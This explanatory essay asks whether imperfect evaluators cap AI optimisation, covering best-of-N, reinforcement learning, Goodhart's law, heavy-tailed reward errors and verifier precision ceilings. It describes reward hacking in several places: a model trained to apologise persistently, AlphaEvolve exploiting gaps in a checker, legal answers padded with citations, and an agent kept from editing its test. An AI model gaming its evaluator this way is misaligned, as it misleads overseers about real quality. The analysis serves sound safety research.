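# Does the quality of evaluation limit how far an AI system can be optimised?

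## What does it mean to say that evaluation limits optimisation?

In AI development, optimisation means producing many candidate outputs and favouring those that score well. The evaluator that scores them may be a person, a test suite, a simulation, a laboratory assay or another AI model. Most evaluators make mistakes, so favouring high scores also means favouring outputs that the evaluator overrates. To say that evaluation limits optimisation is to say that these mistakes restrict how good the outputs can become. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a related claim, the "verifier's law", that AI advances furthest on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

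### Generator, evaluator and selection rule

Any optimisation process has a generator that proposes candidates, an evaluator that scores them, and a rule that favours high scores. The simplest case is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N independent answers to one prompt, an evaluator scores each, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring answer. The language model does not change, so all of the improvement comes from selection. The evaluator is often a reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs.

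Reinforcement learning changes the generator as well. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a training run in which a language model wrote 16 answers to each question. For maths problems a rule compared the final answer with the known solution; for programming problems a compiler ran the code against test cases. The algorithm then converted each reward r into an "advantage",

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

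and adjusted the model so that answers with a positive advantage became more probable and the rest less so. Over 10,400 such steps the model's average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates instead of a single model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to 67 mathematical problems. A language model rewrites some of the better programs in the population, and fixed code runs each new program and scores the result, for example by the density of a packing. The higher-scoring programs become the parents of the next generation. The generator must not be able to change the evaluator. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which describes a similar search for programs in particle physics, keeps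 the evaluator outside the files that the coding agent can edit, so the agent cannot raise a score by rewriting the test.

### Fidelity

True quality is how good an output is by the standard people care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The evaluator substitutes a proxy score for true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats human labels, AI labels and automatic checks as proxies, and counts a proxy as misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. Fidelity, then, is how closely the proxy's ranking matches the ranking by true quality, among the outputs that the search reaches.

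The definition concerns order because a score can be wrong about every output and still rank them correctly. The chapter *Noise*, on human decision-making, gives the example of a bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy. Such a scale still identifies the heaviest person in a group. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about rewards. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, best-of-N chooses the same output as it would with the true reward. In DeepSeek's formula, the constant disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. A constant does matter if the selection rule has a fixed pass mark, because it can change which outputs pass.

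Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N's choice depends only on how the scores rank. Adding a constant therefore leaves the choice unchanged, as does any other rescaling that preserves the order. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to rescaling, because the size of an advantage depends on the gaps between scores as well as on their order.

The second half of the definition, about the outputs that the search reaches, matters just as much. With N candidates, best-of-N draws its answer from roughly the top 1/N of outputs by score. At N = 64, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1%. An evaluator that confuses bad outputs with terrible ones therefore does almost no harm, but a few overrated outputs at the top can decide the result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated the effect for reinforcement learning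 by reversing the ranking of either the best or the worst outputs without changing the overall spread of scores. When the top was reversed, results looked acceptable under light optimisation but collapsed under heavier optimisation. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% of outputs correctly soon came close to the best attainable result.

In practice, evaluators with higher average accuracy on ordinary outputs often have higher fidelity too, although the argument so far seems to suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap on N would improve results, ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well as a measure taken only from the top of the ranking. They scored 0.972 and 0.983 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

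### Random and systematic error

Ranking errors can be random or systematic. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next, as when a scale gives a different reading each time someone steps on it, and the average of many readings comes close to the true weight. Systematic errors recur for the same kind of case. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* mentions judges who consistently give sentences that are too high for certain types of crime. A second opinion from a judge with the same habit does not correct the error. Because the habit affects only some crimes, it changes how they rank against the others.

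Even random error makes a search less reliable when each candidate is scored only once, because a candidate can win partly through a lucky score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. Scoring the leading candidates again removes much of the luck.

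Scoring an output a second time doesn't remove systematic error, and a process that learns can produce more and more of whatever triggers the error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The model trained against it apologised persistently, and the run collapsed. Georgiev and colleagues met the same problem with evaluators made of ordinary code. Some of their tasks required a condition, such as a function being positive, to hold everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at separate points, and AlphaEvolve found constructions that exploited the gaps between them. Evaluators of this kind return the same score every time they run on the same object, so any error in the score is systematic.

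Random and systematic errors call for different remedies, and developers often apply both. To build the training data for its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had a language model compare each pair of answers four times and averaged the verdicts, which reduces random error. DeepSeek also shuffled the order of the answers, because the judging model might favour a position. Shuffling turns that systematic error into a random one, which averaging then reduces. Because the model might also favour long answers, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length.

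### Optimisation pressure and KL divergence

Whether an error does damage depends on how hard the process selects for the score. This is the optimisation pressure. In best-of-N the obvious measure is N itself. Reinforcement learning has no such count, so researchers measure how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) ), over outputs y of the optimised model.

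Here p_old(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to output y, and p_new(y) is the probability after optimisation. The result is zero when the two models behave identically. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat means that the optimised model's outputs are, by geometric mean, about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the starting model.

For best-of-N there is a simple formula. Place every possible output on a line from 0 to 1 in order of its score. A single draw lands anywhere on the line with equal probability, whereas the highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1) at position u, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density. Since the average of log u for the highest draw is −1/N, this comes to

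KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

That gives about 0.6 nats for N = 4, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to N = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats. Once N is large, each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers state as an equality, is an upper bound on the KL divergence. The bound is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that the N draws seldom repeat one, as is usually the case for long answers. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, best-of-N selection can at most make it give the better one every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the formula keeps growing with N.

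KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-N, both to improve a model and to optimise it too far. The location of the evaluator's errors matters more than how far the model moves, because a model can move a long way in directions unrelated to the score, or a short way towards an output the evaluator overrates. Wahi constructs an example with three outputs of equal true quality, one of which the evaluator overrates. A shift of 0.28 nats away from that output reduces the effect of the overrating, while a shift of 0.013 nats towards it increases the effect.

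### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that evaluation limits optimisation may mean one of three things. The weakest version is that an imperfect evaluator makes the gains from optimisation smaller. A stronger version is that the gains stop at a ceiling. The strongest is that true quality eventually falls while the evaluator's score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

| Version | Supporting observation | Refuting observation |
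|---|---|---|
| Smaller gains | A more accurate evaluator gets better results from the same candidates | The flawed evaluator does just as well at equal pressure |
| Ceiling | True quality levels off, and the level rises when only the evaluator improves | True quality keeps rising, or a better evaluator leaves the level where it was |
| Decline | The proxy score rises while an independent measure of quality falls | The independent measure holds steady or rises at the highest pressure |

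All three can be true of different evaluators. Gui and colleagues analysed the case where each score is the true quality plus an error unrelated to the output, which is purely random error if the search scores every candidate once. If large errors are very rare, as under a bell curve, true quality keeps rising with N. If they are somewhat more common, it reaches a plateau. If extreme errors are common enough, the top scores are almost entirely due to luck, and the chosen output is no better on average than one picked at random. So even random errors can produce a decline, although much of the practical concern is about systematic ones.

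Accuracy can fall while the proxy reward rises, as it did when *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model in training on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, and accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That is a difference of only 14 questions, but the decline was clear by the end of training. On a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had also filled up with citations and legal phrasing, which points to a systematic error in the reward.

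*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-N accuracy on school-level maths problems rises and then falls as N grows. With a more cautious selection method, accuracy on the same problems kept improving, so a shortage of good answers is very unlikely to have caused the fall.

The cleanest test keeps the candidate answers fixed and changes only how they are scored. Gui and colleagues took 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems and had one reward model score them twice, then measured accuracy when the top-scoring answer was chosen from N candidates. When the model saw both question and answer, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and showed no statistically clear drop afterwards. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell six percentage points by N = 256. The missing question may not have caused this fall, since masking the question while keeping the usual format produced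 no clear drop. Whatever the cause, the difference came from the scoring, because the answers were identical.

The same study is evidence against treating decline as normal. Among 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six, all in code generation. In one of the six, quality clearly rose and then fell, and in three others it fell as soon as N exceeded 1.

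A rising curve refutes the strong version only for the budgets tested. A defect confined to the top thousandth of outputs, for example, stays almost invisible until N approaches 1,000. Ceilings are also hard to establish, because a slow rise looks much like a plateau. Under bell-curve errors, the gain grows roughly as the square root of log N, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies it by only about 1.4. An early fall can mislead too, because quality may rise later. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, true quality can follow four patterns as optimisation pressure grows: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

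### Limits that come from elsewhere

A search can also stall because the generator never produces a good candidate, in which case even a perfect evaluator doesn't help. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes hard questions on which all of a model's sampled attempts are wrong. In DeepSeek's scheme, every attempt at such a question gets the same accuracy reward, so that reward does not favour any answer over another. Some developers drop these questions from training.

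Georgiev and colleagues found a generator limit when they used AlphaEvolve to search for the smallest Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry that meet a condition on lines. AlphaEvolve at first found only mediocre constructions, although the evaluator measured the size of the sets correctly throughout. After the researchers told it that a certain smaller size was possible, it quickly found much better constructions and eventually reached that size. On the same family of problems, a cheap language model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

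Too little computing power can also make it look as if evaluation is limiting optimisation. On a different problem, AlphaEvolve runs with 20 parallel threads passed the best published result much sooner than runs with 2. Someone who stopped the slower runs early might have wrongly blamed the scoring for their failure to beat that result.

We can tell these limits apart by changing one part at a time. If the candidate pool contains a better output than the one selected, the evaluator is the limit. Otherwise, improving the result requires a better generator or a longer search. But the parts are not independent. An evaluator can have a serious flaw that does no harm for years because the generator never produces the outputs that the evaluator overrates. Fidelity depends on which outputs the search reaches, so a stronger generator or a larger budget can lower an evaluator's fidelity even when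 the evaluator itself hasn't changed.

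## How much real quality does a search gain from an imperfect score?

When a generator produces good candidates, the gain from choosing among them depends on how closely the score follows true quality and how common very large scoring errors are. These errors can eliminate the gain even when the score is almost perfect on ordinary outputs.

### The correlation formula

In the simplest case, true quality V and the proxy score S are jointly normal. Each follows a bell curve, and a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and call their correlation r. Then

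V = r·S + √(1 − r²)·Z,

where Z is another bell-curve variable, independent of S. Best-of-N chooses by S alone, so the winner's Z is still zero on average, and

expected quality of the winner = r × (expected maximum of N normal draws).

The expected maximum is about 1.54 for N = 10, 3.24 for N = 1,000 and 4.86 for N = 1,000,000. With r = 0.9, the highest-scoring of ten candidates is therefore expected to be about 1.39 standard deviations better than average. With r = 0.3, the highest-scoring of a million is expected to be only slightly better, at 1.46.

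| Correlation r | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 2.92 | 4.37 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.86 |

Low fidelity in this case discounts the gain by a fixed proportion, and true quality keeps rising as N grows. But extra candidates are an expensive way to make up for a poor score, because the expected maximum grows so slowly. (Drug researchers call r the predictive validity of a screening test.)

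If the errors are random, averaging repeated scores takes far fewer evaluations than searching more candidates. A score that correlates with true quality at r = 0.3 has an error variance about ten times the variance of true quality. Averaging 43 scores per candidate divides the error variance by 43 and raises r to 0.9. Scoring ten candidates this way takes 430 evaluations and gains nearly as much true quality as scoring a million candidates once each. If the errors are systematic, averaging leaves r at 0.3.

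The correlation between score and quality is lower among the top scorers than in the whole population. If it is 0.9 overall, it is only about 0.54 within the top 1% of scores, because those scores differ so little from one another. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that it falls to zero, very slowly, as selection tightens. Even when a score barely ranks the top candidates, it may still have selected them well, because average quality keeps rising as selection tightens. For this reason, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign.

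### The optimiser's curse

Even when selection works, the winner's score is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrated this with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased and has a random error with a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper puts it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The best option is chosen 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second. The original paper gave much smaller disappointments, 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error.

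Poor evaluators make the curse much worse. Suppose each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and measure scores and quality in standard deviations of true quality. The winning score then averages 1.71 in the search with r = 0.9 and ten candidates, and 16.2 in the search with r = 0.3 and a million candidates, although the two winners are about equally good.

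The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average:

corrected score = average + r² × (score − average).

Here r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. The correction changes 1.71 to 1.39 and 16.2 to 1.46, which are the correct values.

Shrinking every score by the same proportion makes the forecast accurate but doesn't change which candidate is chosen, because the scores stay in the same order. The order can change if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true quality has an average of zero and a variance of 1. One candidate scores 4 on a test with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 on a test with an error variance of 0.25. Their corrected scores are 1 and 1.6, so the second candidate is the better choice.

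The correction requires an estimate of r. If the errors are random, scoring the same candidates twice shows how much of the variation is noise. Systematic errors recur in both scorings, so this method counts them as differences in quality and shrinks the scores too little.

People disagree about how much harm the curse does. The forum post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that it will defeat most plans for aligning AI with human values once optimisation is strong enough. One reply objects that the curse leaves optimisers disappointed but no worse off than people who don't optimise. Its author says this depends on some assumptions about the errors, but expects those assumptions to be fairly weak. The objection is correct for bell curves but can fail for other distributions.

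### Heavy-tailed errors

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. This happens extremely fast in a bell curve but more slowly than any exponential decay in a heavy-tailed distribution, where a single value can therefore be far larger than all the others.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a score equal to true quality plus an independent error. Its simplest model of optimisation keeps only outputs that score above a threshold t. An output of quality v passes if its error is larger than t − v, so better outputs can pass with smaller errors. How much this helps them depends on the tail of the error distribution. The table shows the probability that an output of quality 1 passes, divided by the probability that an output of quality 0 does.

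| Error distribution | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 110 | 15,000 | 310 million |
| Exponential, P(error > x) = e^(−x) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, P(error > x) = 1/x³ | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

If the score's errors follow a bell curve, an output's true quality matters more for passing the threshold as the threshold rises. If the errors are exponentially distributed, better outputs keep a constant advantage, so the gain in true quality levels off. It levels off at one standard deviation above average if true quality follows a standard bell curve. If the errors follow a power law, nearly every output that passes a high threshold does so because of a huge error, and good outputs pass hardly more often than mediocre ones.

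Kwa and colleagues proved the two extreme results in general form. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to that of unselected outputs. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. An earlier forum post by Thomas and Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), explains the difference. With bell curves, an output most easily reaches a high total by combining moderately high quality with a moderately high error. With heavy tails, it most easily does so through one extreme value, usually an error if errors have the heavier tail. If quality has the heavier tail, the extreme value is usually quality, and selection works very well.

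Even when a score correlates almost perfectly with true quality, selecting too strictly on it can lose nearly all the gain in quality. Suppose that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the score's error exceeds x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5 for any x above 0.01. Nearly all errors are then tiny, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.999. The top 1.7% of outputs by score have an average quality of 0.99, but the average falls to 0.64 for the top one in 230,000 and to 0.52 for the top one in 28 million, close to the 0.5 average of unselected outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted the same rise and fall in quality for a similar distribution.

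Anyone who knew this distribution could avoid the fall by correcting the scores. A score near 1 usually belongs to an output with a quality near 1, whereas a score of 2 requires an error of at least 1. The corrected score therefore starts to fall once the raw score passes about 1, and the output with the highest corrected score is no longer the one with the highest raw score. Scoring the outputs again also avoids the fall, but only if the errors are random.

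Developers often penalise KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep a model from exploiting its evaluator. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Under the power law in the table, a model can raise its average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats if one in every hundred of its answers has an error above 1,000. It can achieve the same rise with only 0.0003 nats if one in every 100,000 answers has an error above a million. In both cases true quality is practically unchanged. The proof shows that such models exist, but training may not find them.

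Best-of-N can find an extreme output only by drawing it by chance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of moderately heavy tails, the best-of-N score grows no faster than a power of log N. Even with this limit, the true quality of the selected output can fall back to average.

### Errors that depend on the output

All these results are cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types. The optimiser's curse and the heavy-tail result are both regressional, meaning that selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In the extremal type, selection reaches outputs where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The causal type occurs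 when an intervention breaks that relationship, and the adversarial type occurs when someone with other goals exploits the measure. Choosing among fixed candidates with independent errors involves only the regressional type.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. Thomas and Kwa expected ambitious plans to vary more in value and be harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their forum post argued that proxies typically work in familiar situations and fail elsewhere, which is the extremal type. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Another commenter, rotatingpaguro, argued that independent, additive errors are natural when a complex system undergoes small disturbances, but that strong optimisation goes far beyond these.

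The correlation formula still holds when the error is correlated with true quality, as long as the two are jointly normal, because r already accounts for that correlation. Other kinds of dependence can create a ceiling even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator makes errors only on outputs whose true quality is between −1 and 1. Those errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4. At a high threshold, almost all the selected outputs are middling ones with large positive errors, because outputs good enough to pass without an error are much rarer. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the middling outputs need the smallest errors to pass.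 There would be no ceiling if errors of that size affected all outputs equally.

The outcome is worse if the evaluator is least reliable on bad outputs. Gui and colleagues proved that, when errors follow a bell curve, extreme selection picks outputs from the quality level where errors vary most. In four of their six simulations with larger errors on worse outputs, quality clearly declined, and in the steepest decline it ended below that of random choice. The evaluator in one of those four still had an ordinary ranking accuracy of 0.83. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which average quality falls without limit, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every quality level. The errors differ only in having heavier tails for worse outputs.

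When errors depend on quality, how heavy the error's tail is no longer predicts the result. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors occur mainly on poor outputs, so selection drives true quality towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Dependence can also prevent true quality from collapsing. rotatingpaguro suggested considering heavy-tailed distributions that keep the oval shape of the bell-curve case. In these, extreme errors and extreme qualities tend to occur in the same outputs, and average quality still rises linearly with the score.

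### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by a language model with the larger one, Starling 7B. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that Starling scored at 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

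These tests measured the tails of the scores, which are only indirect evidence about the errors. Samples of this size also give little information about rarer outputs. Gui and colleagues simulated a mildly heavy-tailed error. Under such an error, best-of-N must eventually return to average quality, but their results were still improving at N = 512.

Gao and colleagues observed that true quality falls under stronger optimisation, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are dependent, but they allow that the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

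Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found the kind of dependence that could cause such a fall. They used reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The higher average helps correct answers when N is small, and the wider spread helps wrong answers when N is large. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

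N* = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ].

Suppose the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation for correct answers is 1. N* is about 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, but about 3,000 if it is 1.25. Small differences in spread can therefore determine whether an experiment shows any decline. This may partly explain why Gui and colleagues found so few declines in their 65 pairings, where each question had only 32 answers. Reward models usually make systematic errors, so scoring the answers again would not move the turning point.

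## Why does more sampling stop helping when the checker accepts wrong answers?

When answers are either right or wrong, the evaluator can be a verifier, which accepts or rejects each answer instead of ranking them. A program's test suite is a common example. Developers often have a model write answers until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the success rate of this procedure levels off, however many answers the model writes.

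### The precision ceiling

Suppose that the generator answers a task correctly with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t, the true positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability f, the false positive rate. A new answer is then correct and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). In all other cases the verifier rejects it and the model tries again. The probability that the first accepted answer is correct is therefore

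precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

More samples make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change the precision, so success cannot exceed it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for N samples. If the procedure submits a random one of the accepted answers, and fails when there are none, then

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + f(1 − p).

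Here s is the probability that the verifier accepts a given answer. The table compares success with coverage for a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct.

| Samples N | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Success, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 18% | 13% |
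| 100 | 100% | 82% | 87% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% | 100% | 27% |

The same verifier sets a much lower ceiling on the harder task, because the generator produces 49 wrong answers for every correct one instead of four. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, here 18. On the harder task, the odds rise from 1:49 to 18:49, so about 27% of accepted answers are correct.

The ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio t/f, so reducing false acceptances usually helps far more than reducing false rejections. On the harder task, raising t from 0.9 to 1 lifts the ceiling only from 27% to 29%, while cutting f from 0.05 to 0.005 instead lifts it from 27% to 79%.

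False rejections mostly increase the number of samples needed. But if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a task, t = 0 and sampling never succeeds. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests verifiers written by language models, found that this happens often. In one batch, about a third of 222 verifiers rejected everything on their task, and these produced over 93% of all false rejections.

The formula applies to random and systematic errors as long as the verifier checks each answer once. It also assumes a fixed generator, whereas training repeatedly on accepted answers would change p.

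### Unit tests as verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first described this ceiling for unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The researchers had language models write programs for two sets of short coding tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites for the same tasks to determine which programs were correct. Some errors that the original tests missed were systematic. For example, when the task was to return the positive numbers in a list, a model wrote a program that also converted them to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

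For many of the weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so these models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong.

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data and found that f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, is higher for stronger models. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Both results can be true, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect but much rarer. If t = 1, a generator with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31 has a ceiling of 97%, while one with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 has a ceiling of 88%.

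Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern when language models did the checking. Verifiers caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger generators. They also accepted a smaller share of correct answers on harder problems, so t tends to fall along with p. A good verifier can still narrow the gap between generators. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, the accuracy gap between the smaller and larger models shrank by 76%.

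On any one task, the success rate given by the formula levels off as N grows and never falls. But the overall benefit can fall if submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting nothing. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, which solves 58% of tasks easily (p = 0.87) and struggles with the rest (p = 0.13). The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so the success rate can't exceed 96% on easy tasks or 37% on hard ones. After a few attempts, nearly all the easy tasks have an accepted answer, so further sampling mainly adds accepted answers to hard tasks, and most of those are wrong. Even if sampling is free, the best number of attempts is therefore small. It is two in this example if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. In their experiments, it was at most five for all four models when a wrong answer did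 four times as much harm as a correct one did good.

### The gap between coverage and success

Majority voting, which submits the model's most common answer, levels off in a similar way. Iyengar analysed 10,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 competition problems from a collection called MATH. Majority voting stalled near 43% accuracy, while coverage reached 98%. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, more samples only reinforce the error.

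Differences in difficulty widen the gap. On average, the model solved a problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but actual coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Later gains in coverage come mainly from hard problems like these, which have the lowest precision ceilings.

Success also levels off when the verifier is a language model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, paired each of 12 models as generator with each of the 12 as verifier, and drew up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. They predicted the improvement as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. The predictions tracked the results more closely with ten attempts than with three, as one would expect if success approaches the precision. Models gained least from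 checking their own answers. More capable models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models, so a verifier's f depends on which generator it is paired with.

Iyengar estimated p, t and f from 32 labelled answers to each task in a calibration set, then used the formula to forecast success for up to 8,192 samples per task. With a simulated verifier whose false positive rate averaged 0.1, the forecasts were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law, which assumes continued growth. With real tests on programming problems, the errors were 2.1 points for the formula and 2.8 for the power law. Those tests rarely accepted wrong programs, so the ceiling mattered less.

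### Stricter pass marks and the ROC curve

Many verifiers produce a score, and the user chooses the pass mark. A stricter pass mark lowers f but also lowers t, which hurts when there are few attempts. Iyengar examined a coding agent's attempts to fix real software issues, using scores that a language model gave each fix. With one attempt per issue, submitting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt. Stricter pass marks became worthwhile as the number of attempts grew.

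*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens as the pass mark keeps rising. It uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the highest available t against each value of f. A pass mark that accepts everything is at the top-right corner, where both rates are 1. As the pass mark rises, the verifier moves along the curve towards the origin, where it accepts almost nothing, and the average number of samples needed for one acceptance, 1/s, increases.

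The precision at any point on the curve depends on t/f, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. As the point approaches the origin, this slope approaches the slope of the curve itself. If m is the slope of the curve at the origin, the accuracy with unlimited sampling is therefore

limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p).

Best-of-N has the same ceiling, because choosing the highest score among very many answers is like applying a very strict pass mark. For example, m = 18 again gives ceilings of 82% and 27%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the curve starts above zero and the ceiling is 100%.

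Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach the precision ceiling by a different method in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. They limit how far the selected outputs may move from the generator's original distribution, then relax the limit. Beyond a certain point, relaxing it no longer improves accuracy, and the remaining shortfall comes from the verifier's errors.

Results at small budgets don't reveal the ROC curve's slope at the origin, because they depend on other parts of the curve. With two samples, best-of-N accuracy depends only on p and the area under the curve. The earlier verifier, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, has an area of 0.925, and so does one that never accepts a wrong answer but accepts only 85% of correct ones. The table shows the best-of-N accuracy of both on a task with p = 0.02, with ties broken at random.

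| Verifier | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 3.7% | 13.5% | 27% | 27% |
| t = 0.85, f = 0 | 3.7% | 16.0% | 82% | 100% |

Dorner and colleagues proved that the accuracy observed up to any given sampling budget is compatible with accuracy later falling to 0% or rising to 100%, depending on how the checker scores answers. If higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be correct as lower-scoring ones, the checker's ROC curve is concave and accuracy cannot fall with more sampling. But it may still stop improving immediately or rise all the way to 100%.

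They saw the same problem in an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. With a small generator, a verifier with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion at low budgets, but a clear gap appeared at higher ones. Iyengar's forecasts use labelled answers to estimate the verifier's error rates instead of only extending an accuracy curve, so they don't contradict the proof.

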